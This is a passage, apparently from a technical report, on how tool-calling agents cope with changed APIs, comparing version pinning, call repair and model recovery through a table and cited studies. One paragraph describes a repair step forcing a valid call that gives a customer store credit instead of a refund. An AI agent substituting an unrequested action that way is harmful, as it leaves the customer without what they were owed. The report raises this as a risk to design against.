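| `amount` becomes `refund_amount` | Old call works until the version ends (reasoned) | Catches the missing field and usually repairs the call (measured) | Small models recover from most such errors on easy tasks (measured) |
| The endpoint moves | Old address works until the version ends (reasoned) | Catches an old tool name, but not a new address behind the same name (reasoned) | Small models can switch tools if the error names the new one (measured) |
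| `amount` is now in cents | Keeps dollars until the version ends (reasoned) | Misses the change, because 25 is still valid (reasoned) | Can't help if no description or response reveals the unit (reasoned) |
| The endpoint is retired without a replacement | Delays the loss (reasoned) | Catches the call, but can't provide another tool (reasoned) | A small model learned to report impossible tasks (measured) |

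Pinning is the only one of the three safeguards that protects against a silent change of unit even if nobody notices it. But none of these studies measured how many failures pinning prevents, and many services offer no version to pin. Before a service retires the old version, somebody still has to update the tool descriptions and the agent's notes, and test the new version, for example with the inputs that Chen and colleagues derived from release notes.

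A repair step that must produce a valid call could make the retirement of a tool more harmful. If a shop has removed its refund tool but still has one for store credit, the repair step may give the customer credit instead of money. The host should let the model answer that no suitable tool exists.

The closest test to the switch to cents is in Xu and colleagues' study, where a calendar changed the unit for event length from minutes to seconds without documenting it. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 15 percent of the time, which rose to 56 percent when they were told to read back the result. They still made the wrong entry first and then corrected it, so a small trial refund would be safer for payments.
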